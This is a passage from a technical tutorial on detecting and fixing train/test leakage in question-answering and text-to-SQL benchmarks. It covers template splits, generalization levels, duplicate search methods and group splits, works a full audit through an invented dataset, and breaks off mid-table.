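How strict a template split is depends on how templates are defined. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues replaced names and numbers but kept the tables and columns. WikiSQL, a dataset of 80,654 generated questions, has almost no repetition under that definition, with 77,840 distinct queries. Replacing the table and column names too leaves only 488 patterns, one of which accounts for more than half of the dataset. A query split of WikiSQL would therefore appear free of leakage but still leave the most common pattern in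 both the training and test sets. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) describes a stricter split that also masks tables and columns.

The effect of the split also depends on the formal language. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues repeated their comparison on ATIS and GeoQuery with logical formulas in place of SQL, and the type of split made little difference. The formulas follow the wording of the question more closely than SQL does. "What flights do you have from bwi to sfo" and "i need a reservation from bwi to sfo" ask for the same thing but have different formulas, because only the first mentions flights. A split by formula can therefore put equivalent questions in different sets. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues also suggest a more favourable explanation, that the formulas are built from smaller reusable parts, which makes a model more likely to learn those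 parts.

Another option is to hold out whole databases, so that the test questions are about tables that are not in the training set. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes this *database split* as coming after random splits and query splits.

Some benchmark makers deliberately use the same templates for training and testing. In *EHRSQL* (2023), a benchmark for querying hospital records, every question template occurs in the training, validation and test sets, and only the paraphrases differ. A physician rated the importance of each template, and the more important ones have more test questions. If hospital staff ask a limited range of questions, the overlap is part of the task, as repeated queries are for a search engine.

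*Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) reports that, across more than 20,000 generated questions about 376 databases, the most common 13% of query templates covered 90% of the queries. But these questions were generated from the structure of the databases, and users' questions may be less repetitive. ATIS has 947 distinct queries for 5,280 questions about flights, which suggests that users' questions can be quite varied even in a narrow field.

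### Three levels of generalization

A split by template sorts test questions into seen and unseen, but a query can be new in more than one way. In *Beyond I.I.D*, Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020) distinguish three levels according to the query's *schema items*, which are its relations, classes (such as "theatre") and functions (such as counting), but not the names of particular people or places. Let $S_q$ be the schema items in the query for question $q$, and $S_{\text{train}}$ all those that occur in training.

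- *Familiar* (their term is "i.i.d."): $S_q \subseteq S_{\text{train}}$, and the question comes from the same distribution as the training questions.
- *New combination* ("compositional"): $S_q \subseteq S_{\text{train}}$, but no training question has a query of this form.
- *Unseen schema item* ("zero-shot"): at least one member of $S_q$ is not in $S_{\text{train}}$.

A question about theatres that seat at least 10,000 people and have staged a show produced by Bob Boyett needs the relations for theatre capacity, staging and producer. If the training questions cover all three relations but never combine them in this way, the question is a new combination. If no training question uses the relation for theatre capacity, the test question contains an unseen schema item.

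Gu and colleagues built the GrailQA benchmark around these levels. It has 64,331 questions about Freebase, and its test set is 25% familiar questions, 25% new combinations and 50% questions from ten subject areas absent from training.

Gu and colleagues compared two versions of a query-writing model at each level, one using GloVe, a fixed list of word vectors, and one using BERT, a pretrained language model that takes context into account. Switching from GloVe to BERT raised F1 from 51.6 to 53.9 on familiar questions, from 18.5 to 36.0 on new combinations, and from 3.1 to 29.3 on unseen schema items. A random split would have made BERT's advantage look small.

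More recent scores come from Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *GAPD*, who tested trained systems alongside general-purpose models that they prompted to explore the graph step by step. These are F1 scores on GrailQA:

| System | Familiar | New combination | Unseen schema item |
|---|---|---|---|
| RnG-KBQA (2022), trained | 89.0 | 68.9 | 74.7 |
| GAPD (2026), trained | 93.8 | 87.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, prompted | 68.6 | 68.8 | 81.9 |
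| GPT-5.3 Codex, prompted | 64.3 | 65.6 | 79.6 |

The prompted models, which can serve as rough controls, do about equally well on familiar questions and new combinations, so the new combinations don't seem to be harder in themselves. RnG-KBQA's 20-point gap between the two therefore probably reflects what it learned from similar training queries. GAPD has cut that gap to under seven points.

The prompted models score 13 to 15 points higher on questions with unseen schema items than on familiar questions. This suggests that the questions with unseen items are easier, and that RnG-KBQA's score of 74.7 overstates its ability. Dutt, Khosla and colleagues offer a likely reason in *Designing harder benchmarks for evaluating zero-shot generalizability in Question Answering*. Of the questions with unseen schema items that they analysed in GrailQA's development set, 78.5% have the simplest possible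 structure, a single step from a named entity to the answer. Systems have trained on this structure more than any other, even though the relations in these questions are new.

Dutt and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions, each with an unseen schema item, and spread them fairly evenly over seven structures. RnG-KBQA's F1 was 68.8 on these questions, down from 90.9 on GrailQA's own unseen-item questions. It was given the correct entities in both tests, which raises its scores above those in the table. It scored 93.3 on single-step questions in both tests, so the new questions were not uniformly harder. On three-step chains it scored only 19.8, partly because it selects from a list of candidate queries that excludes such chains.

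Step-by-step access to the graph probably helps the prompted models a lot by showing them which relations are available. *CompoST* (2025) tested language models on writing DBpedia queries directly. Without examples, the models scored between 0.01 and 0.04 F1, and even after training on the task they struggled with new combinations.

### Classifying and re-splitting an existing benchmark

GrailQA was expensive to build, and Freebase has been discontinued. Jiang and Usbeck (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Question Answering Datasets and Their Generalizability*, therefore wrote a program that assigns the three levels to the questions of any benchmark with formal queries. One of their examples is "How many countries are on the continent of North America?", which has this Wikidata query, simplified and with readable names in place of the identifiers:

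```
COUNT  ?x
WHERE  ?x  instance_of  country .
       ?x  continent    North_America .
```

The program extracts the schema terms and sorts them, which gives (COUNT, continent, instance_of). It then compares this list with the training set:

1. If some training question has exactly the same list, the test question is familiar. "How many countries are in Africa?" would be enough.
2. If no training question has the same list but every term in it occurs somewhere in training, the question is a new combination. This would happen if training had a question that lists the countries of Africa and another that counts a director's films, but none that counts things on a continent.
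3. If any term is missing from training altogether, the question has an unseen schema item.

The method is quick but coarser than Gu and colleagues' definition, and it makes a test set look more familiar than it is in two ways. A sorted list doesn't show how the terms fit together, so "Who are the children of her spouse?" and "Who are the spouses of her children?" would count as the same structure because they use the same two relations. In the North America example, the list also omits the class of countries, so a question asking how many mountains the continent has would count as familiar.

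Jiang and Usbeck re-split a benchmark by pooling all its questions and grouping those with the same list of schema items. They set aside a random selection of groups, keep for the test set the questions with a schema item that is missing from the remaining pool, and return the rest. They repeat this for questions with new combinations of schema items, then draw the familiar test questions at random from what is left. Returning questions to the pool can make an unseen item familiar again, so the program classifies every test question against the finished training set. Users can choose how much of the test set comes from each of these three categories.

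The test sets changed considerably:

| Test set | Familiar | New combination | Unseen schema item |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-QuAD, original | 43.4% | 55.9% | 0.7% |
| LC-QuAD, re-split | 21.0% | 64.6% | 14.4% |
| LC-QuAD 2.0, original | 76.5% | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| LC-QuAD 2.0, re-split | 40.6% | 32.7% | 26.8% |

The re-split percentages for LC-QuAD 2.0 may be slightly off. The counts behind them add up to 9,900 questions, but Jiang and Usbeck report a test set of 6,044.

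The effect on scores is much less clear. Jiang and Usbeck stress that TeBaQA, a system that matches questions to query templates, fell to an F1 of zero on the re-split LC-QuAD, and they attribute its earlier success to leaked templates. But its earlier F1 was only 2.5, so the drop was small. HGNet, a neural system that first outlines a query and then fills it in, fell from 52.1 to 49.5. BART, the language model from the closed-book experiments, was trained here to write queries, and its score rose from 22.4 to 26.6. On LC-QuAD 2.0, BART fell from 4.1 to 2.9.

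If the original split had inflated scores through shared structures, HGNet should have done worst on the new questions with unseen schema items. It scored 50.0 on familiar questions, 49.4 on new combinations and 49.2 on unseen items. Because these scores differ by only 0.8 points, the experiment is weak evidence of template leakage, and the main evidence is still Finegan-Dollak and colleagues' results. The classification is still useful because it shows, for example, that LC-QuAD's original test set had just seven questions with unseen schema items, too few to measure performance on them.

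Jiang and Usbeck also surveyed 25 benchmarks, and they seem to contradict themselves on ComplexWebQuestions. Their table lists it as having no new combinations, but in the text they name "CWQ", its usual abbreviation, as one of two exceptions that do test them. They most likely mean Compositional Wikidata Questions, a different benchmark, in which they measured 50.9% new combinations.

Neither Jiang and Usbeck nor Gu and colleagues measured this for ComplexWebQuestions. Gu and colleagues also class it as familiar only, because they take its test set to be a random sample, which isn't true of version 1.1. But query structures can still be shared when the seeds are divided. Talmor and Berant's 687 phrase templates can occur on both sides of the split, and seeds about the presidents of two different countries can lead to queries that differ only in the names. The benchmark includes its SPARQL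 queries, so running Jiang and Usbeck's program on the training and development sets would show whether they share structures.

### New combinations in questions about images

Visual questions have no formal queries, so in *C-VQA*, Agrawal, Kembhavi and colleagues (2017) used the words of the question and answer instead. They reduced each question in the first VQA dataset to its main words, so that "What color are the cones?" and "What is the color of the cones?" both became "what, color, cone". They grouped questions that had the same reduced form and the same answer, then divided the groups between training and test with the greedy procedure that VQA-CP later used. A model might see green plates and red stop lights in training, then be tested on a red plate.

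In the ordinary split, 32.5% of the question-answer pairs in the validation set also appear in the training set. C-VQA's test set shares no pairs with its training set, but 98.8% of the words in the test pairs, counting repeats, still appear in training.

All five models that Agrawal and colleagues trained on both the original VQA split and C-VQA scored lower on C-VQA, by 6 to 11 points. NMN, which assembles a network to fit each question, lost the least (54.8 to 49.1), and SAN lost the most (55.9 to 45.3), so SAN went from scoring above NMN to scoring below it. The same photograph can appear in both the training and test sets, but this helps models little. When Agrawal and colleagues shared photographs across an otherwise random split, one model's accuracy rose by only about one point.

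Moving whole groups also shifts the answer frequencies, as it does in VQA-CP. The most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in C-VQA's training set and "skiing" in its test set. For questions beginning "is it", the most common answer changes from "no" in training to "yes" in testing, and two of the models lost about 30 points on these questions. Trouble with new combinations therefore can't account for the whole drop.

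## How to audit an existing split

No single check finds every kind of leakage, so an audit needs several. The seven steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and step 7 reuses the labels from the earlier steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace provenance | The seed, template, document, image and author of each question | The share of test questions with a relative in training | Repeats that different people wrote independently |
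| 2. Search for duplicates | The text of the questions | Pairs of similar questions, for people to check | Related questions with different wording |
| 3. Measure answer overlap | The accepted answers | The share of test questions whose answer is also a training answer | Whether the shared answer is any help |
| 4. Copy the nearest answer | Questions and answers | The score that repetition alone can earn | Leaks between questions that look different |
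| 5. Hide part of the input | Items cut down to one part | The score that patterns in that part can earn | Patterns that involve the hidden part |
| 6. Compare before and after training | A model and the training set | The gain from training | How much of the gain is ordinary learning |
| 7. Score groups separately | A system's answers and the labels from steps 1 to 5 | One score per group | Differences in difficulty between groups |

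### Step 1: provenance

For ComplexWebQuestions, this step only requires comparing the `webqsp_ID` field across the training and test sets. Other datasets may need several comparisons, since two questions can have different seeds but the same template, or different documents but the same author. A shared author matters because a model can learn how that person words questions. If the dataset's makers didn't record a question's origin, auditors may have to reconstruct it, as Linjordet and Balog did with DBNQA's templates.

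Training on questions that share a source with the test questions doesn't always help a model much. To measure the effect, Brown and colleagues divided VSI-Bench into five parts, trained models without images on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every part. A random forest, which combines many simple decision rules, scored 43.0 when they divided the questions at random and 38.8 when they kept all questions about the same scene together. The same change reduced their language model's gain from training only from 17.9 points to 17.0. Shared scenes therefore explain only a small part of what these models learned.

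### Step 2: duplicates

The simplest search looks for identical questions, ignoring capitals and punctuation. It would have found nothing in the three open-domain benchmarks where about 30% of test questions are repeats. A looser search uses *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct words that two questions share divided by the number of distinct words in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

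Lewis and colleagues found the question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" repeated with "the movie" in place of "pink floyd". Each version has seven distinct words, and the two share six, so $J = 6/8 = 0.75$.

Now take two invented siblings, both generated from the seed "Who wrote the national anthem of Orvania?":

- Who wrote the national anthem of the country whose capital is Tarn?
- Which composer gave the nation that pays in orvs its anthem?

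The two questions each have 11 distinct words but share only "the" and "anthem", so $J = 2/20 = 0.10$. Lowering the cut-off far enough to catch them would also flag thousands of unrelated pairs. For example, the unrelated question "Which city hosts the Orvania film festival?" has a similarity of 0.125 to the second question, just because both contain "which" and "the". Comparing seeds instead finds the siblings immediately.

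Text search can also miss paraphrases. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 79 of the 5,000 test questions in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, were rephrasings of questions in its training set. One test question is how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and the matching training question is how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11. Their Jaccard similarity is only about 0.4.

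Many developers look for shared sequences of words instead. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper used sequences of 13 words, but this rarely works for short questions. The average question has nine words in Sen and Saffari's version of Natural Questions and ten in their version of SQuAD, so even identical questions would usually be too short to match. Shorter sequences cause false alarms, especially in multiple-choice benchmarks. Yang and colleagues give the example of two different algebra questions with the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True". Leaving the options out of the comparison avoids this.

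Comparing every test question with every training question is feasible for most benchmarks, including Natural Questions, which has 286 million such pairs. For much larger collections, *MinHash* quickly estimates the Jaccard similarity $J$ of two questions. A program puts all the words in the collection in a random order and records which of each question's words comes first. Two questions have the same first word with probability $J$, because any word in their combined vocabulary is equally likely to come first, and the questions match only if they share that word. The fraction of matches over $k$ random orders estimates $J$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{J(1-J)/k}$, which is about 0.04 for the Pink Floyd pair with 128 orders.

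Programs save more time by cutting each question's list of 128 words into blocks and comparing only questions that match on at least one whole block. With 16 blocks of eight words, the chance that a program compares two questions is $1-(1-J^8)^{16}$. That is 82% for the Pink Floyd pair and less than one in a million for the anthem siblings.

*Embedding similarity* can find paraphrases. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Choosing a cut-off is difficult. Yang and colleagues found that 0.8 works for abstract algebra but misses rephrased sociology questions, while 0.4 flags many unrelated algebra questions.

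Cut-offs vary in practice. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a paper on verifying claims, describes removing a training claim if it has a MinHash similarity of 0.7 or a cosine similarity of 0.90 to a held-out claim. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes searching first for exact matches and samples that share over half their words with a training text, then for cosine similarities between 0.75 and 0.95. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) compares 110 test questions with 174 training questions on four measures, finds no similarity of 0.8 or more, and concludes only that there is no trivial leakage of wording. That caution is justified because a Jaccard similarity cut-off of 0.8 would miss even the Pink Floyd pair.

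Whatever the method, people need to check a sample of the flagged pairs for false alarms and a sample of the unflagged test questions for misses. To find misses, they can look through training questions with similar answers, as Lewis and colleagues' annotators did. If they check 300 unflagged questions and find no repeats, the rate of repeats among all unflagged questions is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly $3/n$, where $n$ is the number checked).

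### Language models as judges

Yang and colleagues proposed using embeddings to find the closest training items for each test item, then having a language model such as GPT-4 judge whether each pair is the same question. They tested this on 200 pairs from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Half were a question and its rephrasing, and half were random pairs. A search for shared ten-word sequences found none of the rephrasings. One embedding search had an F1 between 0.805 and 0.985, depending on the subject, and the language model's was between 0.94 and 0.97. For questions rephrased in Chinese, the same embedding search reached at most 0.18, while the language model stayed at 0.95 or above. The random pairs make this test easier than an audit, where the language model judges only pairs that already look similar.

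Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report more realistic error rates in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They labelled 190 pairs of programming problems by hand and compared their labels with those of Gemini 3 Flash. The model recognized at least 96% of pairs that posed the same problem and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. It did worse on pairs where the training problem was more general and solving it would also solve the test problem. It missed 30.4% of these pairs in CodeForces, a set of competition problems, and 16.5% in MBPP, a set of simpler ones. These rates could differ for short factual questions.

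Spiesberger and colleagues also trained two smaller models as judges. About 97–98% of the pairs they flagged were duplicates, and they found 84–89% of all duplicates. But a quarter of the test pairs were duplicates, far more than you would find in most audits. The CodeForces judge wrongly flagged three of 384 non-duplicates. If only 100 of 10,000 candidate pairs were duplicates, it would find about 84 and wrongly flag about 77 others, so nearly half of its flags would be false. Three errors are too few for a precise estimate, but people still have to check the flags because so many could be false.

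Judges should also see more than the single closest match. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training text of Olmo 3, an open language model, the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, but 75.9% had a duplicate among their closest 100. Standard filters, including those that AI developers have published, each removed at most 6.5% of the duplicates the team found. This result somewhat understates how well the filters work, because Olmo's developers had already filtered the text, leaving mainly the duplicates that such methods miss.

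### Steps 3 and 4: shared and copied answers

A program can measure answer overlap, but on most benchmarks it will flag many test questions that have not leaked. The shared answers that Lewis and colleagues list for Natural Questions include "8" and "the 1830s", which could answer questions about almost anything. In a yes/no benchmark, the overlap is 100% even if the split is clean. The measure is more useful for ruling out leakage, since a test question is very unlikely to have a paraphrase in the training set if its answer never occurs there.

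A nearest-neighbour model, which copies the answer of the most similar training question, gives more direct evidence. Because the model can only copy, a high score is hard to explain without leakage if it is well above the score for always giving the most common answer. This comparison is needed because even copying at random is right about half the time on a yes/no benchmark.

A low score is less informative, because a nearest-neighbour model can miss paraphrases. Lewis and colleagues report results for test questions that annotators had matched with a paraphrase in training. A perfect nearest-neighbour model would have answered nearly all of them correctly, but the version that compares rare words got 31–43% wrong, depending on the benchmark, and the version that compares embeddings got 18–31% wrong. Auditors should therefore run both versions.

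### Step 5: partial-input baselines

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the partial-input baseline, a model trained from scratch and tested on only one part of each input. For visual questions, that part is usually the question without the image. For reading comprehension, it can be the passage without the question.

When testing with shortened questions, it is important to train a new model on them. Sen and Saffari instead gave shortened questions to models trained on full ones. Their SQuAD 2.0 model scored an F1 of 22.8 with only the first word of each question and 49.5 with no question. The score rose mainly because the model did better on unanswerable questions when it had no question to read, so the 49.5 is weak evidence that the passages alone reveal the answers.

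A simpler model can help identify the cue. On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, Brown and colleagues' random forest relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object. Dishwashers, for instance, are all about the same size.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a high score proves that a cue exists, but not that other systems use it. It proposes testing this by moving the cue while leaving everything that determines the right answer unchanged. If a system's answer moves with the cue, the system was relying on it.

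Feng and colleagues' main argument concerns low scores, which many researchers had taken as evidence that a dataset was difficult or well made. They work with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Suppose someone adds a code word to each sentence, A, C or E to the first and B, D or F to the second, according to this scheme:

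| First sentence | Second has B | Second has D | Second has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has A | Follows | Neutral | Contradicts |
| Has C | Contradicts | Follows | Neutral |
| Has E | Neutral | Contradicts | Follows |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so neither sentence's code word predicts the label by itself. A model that sees both code words can label every item correctly without understanding either sentence. A partial-input baseline would not detect this shortcut.

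The unmodified dataset has weaker patterns of the same kind. A BERT model that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the first model's errors ($4.5/29.9$). For example, given the noun "camera" and the sentence "The young boy is crying", the model correctly chose "contradicts". Similar training items pair a sentence about children smiling at a camera with one about a child crying. The word "camera" alone is not a good reason to conclude that a boy isn't crying.

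In visual question answering, a question-only baseline could not have found most of the shortcuts that Dancette and colleagues identified, because they depend partly on objects in the image. Filtering a dataset against weak baselines doesn't guarantee that it is clean. SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark, was built with wrong answers that fooled a group of simple models, some of which were given only part of the input, but BERT then solved it easily with the full input.

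### Step 6: before and after training

A model's score before training on the benchmark measures what general knowledge can achieve, and the gain from training measures how much the dataset adds. Brown and colleagues compared VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions with MMStar, whose questions were selected to require the image. Without images or training, the same language model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench and 24.2 on MMStar, both close to chance, so an audit that stopped there would have rated the two benchmarks about the same. Training on part of each benchmark added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

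Part of any gain may come from learning the answer format. On CV-Bench, another visual benchmark, many of the untrained model's replies began with a word instead of an option letter. Training added 18.4 points if these replies counted as wrong, but 13.1 if they got the credit expected from guessing. The scoring rule can also affect whether a gain appears at all. On MMMU, training did not help when Brown and colleagues measured the probability of the right option, but it added 5.4 points when they measured accuracy.

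Models also learn legitimate skills in training, so Spiesberger and colleagues recommend checking whether the gain carries over to a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. They trained Olmo 3 on half of the 250 murder mysteries in the reasoning benchmark MuSR, along with worked solutions. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 87%, both on the mysteries used in training and on the half the model had not seen. It didn't rise on TrueDetective, a similar benchmark, but this is weak evidence that the gain doesn't carry over, because the model scored near chance there. If training on some of a benchmark's questions can help this much with the others, comparing leaked and clean questions may understate the total effect of leakage.

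### Step 7: separate scores

Any suspected shortcut can define the groups, as the labels for repeated questions and answers did for Natural Questions. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik et al., 2024) measures how much models depend on seven shortcuts in SQuAD, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. To test for this shortcut, a program counts the words between the correct answer and the nearest question word in the passage. It then divides the test questions into two groups at the distance that produces the largest difference in the model's score.

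To allow for chance, Mikula and colleagues drew 100 samples of 800 questions from each group. They report the gap as the 2.5th percentile of the better group's scores minus the 97.5th percentile of the worse group's. For BERT, this gap was 8.6 points of exact match. For SQuAD's human annotators, it was only 0.3 points, so questions with distant answers are not much harder in themselves.

BERT's largest gap, 12.5 points, was between short and long answers, but this was also a false alarm because the gap for people was 13.6 points. Long answers seem to be harder for both people and BERT, probably because it is less clear where they should begin and end.

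Splitting SQuAD by article does not prevent these shortcuts, and testing on a different benchmark may not reveal them. On the same SQuAD questions, RoBERTa, a larger model, had a word-distance gap of 4.8 points when trained on SQuAD, 3.6 when trained on Natural Questions, and 5.2 when trained on TriviaQA. Only training on AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to fool existing models, reduced the gap substantially, to 1.7.

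### The whole audit on 12 questions

This invented dataset is about the country of Orvania and its neighbours. A random split put seven questions in the training set and five in the test set. Each question comes with a short passage, not shown in the table.

| No. | Set | Seed | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | A | Who wrote the national anthem of the country whose capital is Tarn? | Lena Falk |
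| 2 | Training | B | When did the railway to Tarn open? | 1871 |
| 3 | Training | C | How many stars are on the flag of Orvania? | 2 |
| 4 | Training | D | How many lighthouses does Sele have? | 2 |
| 5 | Training | E | How many islands does Breck have? | 5 |
| 6 | Training | F | Which city hosts the Orvania film festival? | Port Ivo |
| 7 | Training | G | What is the tallest mountain on Sele? | Mount Hale |
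| 8 | Test | A | Which composer gave the nation that pays in orvs its anthem? | Lena Falk |
| 9 | Test | H | When did the first railway to Tarn open? | 1871 |
| 10 | Test | I | How many languages does Breck have? | 2 |
| 11 | Test | J | Where did the painter Olof Brandt grow up? | Port Ivo |
| 12 | Test | K | What do people on Sele call their spring festival? | Lantern Night |

Step 4 uses Jaccard similarity to find the nearest training question. The baseline in step 5 uses only the first word of each question and predicts the most common training answer for that word. If no training question starts with that word, it predicts the most common answer overall, which is 2.

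| Test question | 1. Seed in training? | 2. Highest Jaccard similarity | 3. Answer in training? | 4. Copied answer | 5. First word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes (question 1) | 0.13 (question 6) | Yes | Port Ivo, wrong | Port Ivo, wrong |
| 9 | No | 0.88 (question 2) | Yes | 1871, right | 1871, right |
| 10 | No | 0.71 (question 5) | Yes | 5, wrong | 2, right |
| 11 | No | 0.15 (question 2) | Yes | 1871, wrong | 2, wrong |
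| 12 | No | 0.23 (question 7) | No | Mount Hale, wrong | Mount Hale, wrong |

Only the seeds connect question 8 with its sibling, because the text search ranks the unrelated film festival question higher. Question 9 is a paraphrase from a different seed, so the text search finds it but provenance doesn't. With a cut-off of 0.7, the text search also flags question 10, but a person checking the pair would see that one question is about islands and the other is about languages. Step 5 does find a leak in question 10, which is that the usual answer to "How many" is 2. Question 11 is a false alarm in step 3 because it shares its answer with the film festival question by coincidence.

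After a person checks the flags, questions 8, 9 and 10 count as leaked and questions 11 and 12 as clean. For step 6, suppose a reading model answers questions 9 and 12 correctly before training and questions 8, 9, 10 and 12 correctly afterwards. Its score doubles from 40% to 80%. In step 7, its score on the leaked questions rises from one in three to three in three, while its score on the clean questions stays at one in two. Five test questions are too few to prove anything, but the same pattern across several thousand would suggest that most of the gain came from leakage.

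## Building a new partition and reading the fall in score

The audit of the 12 Orvania questions found three leaked test questions. Two of them, about the anthem and the railway, are related to training questions, so a new partition can fix these leaks by keeping related questions in the same set. Building the partition is mostly bookkeeping, but interpreting the fall in score is harder because scores can fall for reasons other than leakage.

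### From links to sets

A group split that allows for several kinds of relation has four steps:

1. Treat every question as a node in a graph.
2. Link two questions if they share a seed, template, document or image, or if one paraphrases the other.
3. Find the *connected components*. Two questions are in the same component if a chain of links leads from one to the other.
4. Assign whole components to the training, development and test sets, keeping each set close to its intended size and mix of question types.

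Linked questions are always in the same component, so no link can run between two sets. To find the components, a program starts with each question on its own and merges two components whenever it finds a link between them. It can skip comparing questions that are already in the same component, which saves a lot of work if each comparison is slow (a language model judging paraphrases, for example). Oga, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Mass*, used this shortcut on a library of molecules, along with quick tests that rule out distant pairs, and needed only 11.5 million slow comparisons for 26 billion pairs.

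In the Orvania dataset, suppose that questions 1 and 2 come with the same passage about Tarn, questions 4, 7 and 12 with one about Sele, and questions 5 and 10 with one about Breck. The components are then:

| Questions | Links | "How many" questions | New set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 8, 9 | Seed (1 and 8), passage (1 and 2), paraphrase (2 and 9) | 0 | Training |
| 4, 7, 12 | Passage | 1 | Test |
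| 5, 10 | Passage | 2 | Training |
| 3 | None | 1 | Training |
| 6 | None | 0 | Training |
| 11 | None | 0 | Test |

Questions 8 and 9 have nothing in common, but a chain through questions 1 and 2 connects them. Questions 6 and 11 share only an answer, so they get no link.

The test set takes a third of the dataset, or four questions, and there are seven ways to build it from whole components. A third of all the questions begin with "How many", so a test set with the same proportion would have 1.3 of them. Two of the seven options have one such question, and the rest have none, two or three. The test set in the table is a random choice between those two. None of its questions has a relative in the training set, though "2" is still the usual answer to "How many" questions in both sets.

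Larger datasets have too many combinations to list, so programs search for a good one instead of the best. A standard tool, scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold*, takes a group label and a class for each item and divides the groups into several test sets of similar composition. The balance is only approximate. In the documentation's example, one class makes up 35% of the 17 items but 50%, 33% and 20% of the three test sets. Balancing may be impossible if a few groups are very large.

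### When almost everything is linked

Links chain together, so a modest number can join most of a dataset. If links were random, a giant component would appear once questions averaged more than one link each. A component can't be split between the training and test sets, so the test set would then have to come from the questions outside the giant component.

Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, measured this in six collections of instructional text. They linked passages that were near-duplicates, then passages from the same document, then both. These are the shares of four collections that ended up in the largest component:

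| Collection | Near-duplicate links | Same-document links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial (government services) | 1.3% | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| MyFixit (repair guides) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 41.6% |
| Human Know-How (how-to articles) | 0.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| WIQA (descriptions of processes) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

A single sentence that appears in two documents joins everything in both. With both kinds of link, the largest possible test set for Doc2Dial has about 380 of 31,602 passages. WIQA has few repeated sentences and stays in small pieces. Zheng and Xu chose MyFixit because they already knew it had the problem, so the table doesn't show how common the problem is.

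The number of components is a poor guide to whether a dataset can still be divided. MyFixit has 5,375 with both kinds of link, which sounds like plenty. A better measure is the effective number of components,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2},$$

where $p_j$ is the share of items in component $j$. It equals the actual number when all components are the same size. For MyFixit it is 5.8, and for Doc2Dial 1.02.

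Linking questions by template as well as by seed would almost certainly cause the same problem in ComplexWebQuestions. Its phrase templates average about 50 questions each, drawn from many seeds, and each seed also has questions built from other templates. A split can avoid sharing either seeds or templates between train and test, but probably not both without discarding data.

The obvious remedy is to use fewer or stricter links, but this again leaves some related questions split between the training and test sets. *Revealing data leakage in protein interaction benchmarks* (2024) gives an example from biology in which researchers split data into components by protein sequence, but 30% of the test interactions still had a structural near-duplicate in the training set.

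Keeping the links and testing on the leftovers can be worse. The molecule library that Oga and colleagues studied had grown from about 29,000 structures to 227,690 while the field's rule for linking molecules stayed the same, and 95.5% of the library had ended up in one component. The leftovers were not typical of the library, since a molecule outside that component was heavier than one inside it 88% of the time. The rule allows a fixed number of changes between linked molecules, and ten changes are a larger share of a small molecule than of a large one, so small molecules link more easily. A rule that linked questions differing by at most three words would probably leave mostly long questions for the test set.

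Another remedy is to break up the giant component by deleting items. In *Lo-Hi*, Steshin (2023) sought to remove as few items as possible while splitting the rest into pieces of suitable size. This removed 1.5% of a dataset of about 6,000 molecules, whereas dividing the data first and then deleting test items too similar to training items removed 17.0%. In *Refnd*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) cut the giant component into *communities*, clusters with many links inside and few between them, and then deleted training items that still had a link to a test item. In their experiment on peptides, they lost about a fifth of the 11,059 items.

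How strict the links should be depends on the data the system will face in use. *ReLaG* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting the cut-off with unlabelled data from actual use. For each candidate cut-off, the program groups the benchmark's items and the new items, then measures how far the benchmark's groups are from one another and how far the new groups are from the benchmark. It picks the cut-off at which the two sets of distances are most alike. If no cut-off makes them similar, the benchmark represents actual use poorly however it is divided. The paper tests this on molecules and proteins, but a company with a log of customers' questions could do the same.

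### Splits designed to be hard

A group split still selects test questions largely at random. Other methods deliberately select unusual questions, as VQA-CP does using answer frequencies.

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, train models only on questions that follow the dataset's common patterns and test them on the exceptions. They call the result a *bias-amplified split*. They have three ways of finding exceptions:

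- Train a model and pick the items on which it has the least confidence in the right answer, averaged over the course of training.
- Do the same with a partial-input baseline.
- Cluster the items by a model's internal representations, and pick those whose label is in the minority in their cluster.

They applied these methods to four datasets of sentence or question pairs. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions are duplicates. These are RoBERTa's accuracies, with exceptions chosen by clustering:

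| Training data | MultiNLI, all test items | MultiNLI, exceptions | QQP, all test items | QQP, exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 90.4 | 71.9 | 92.0 | 73.5 |
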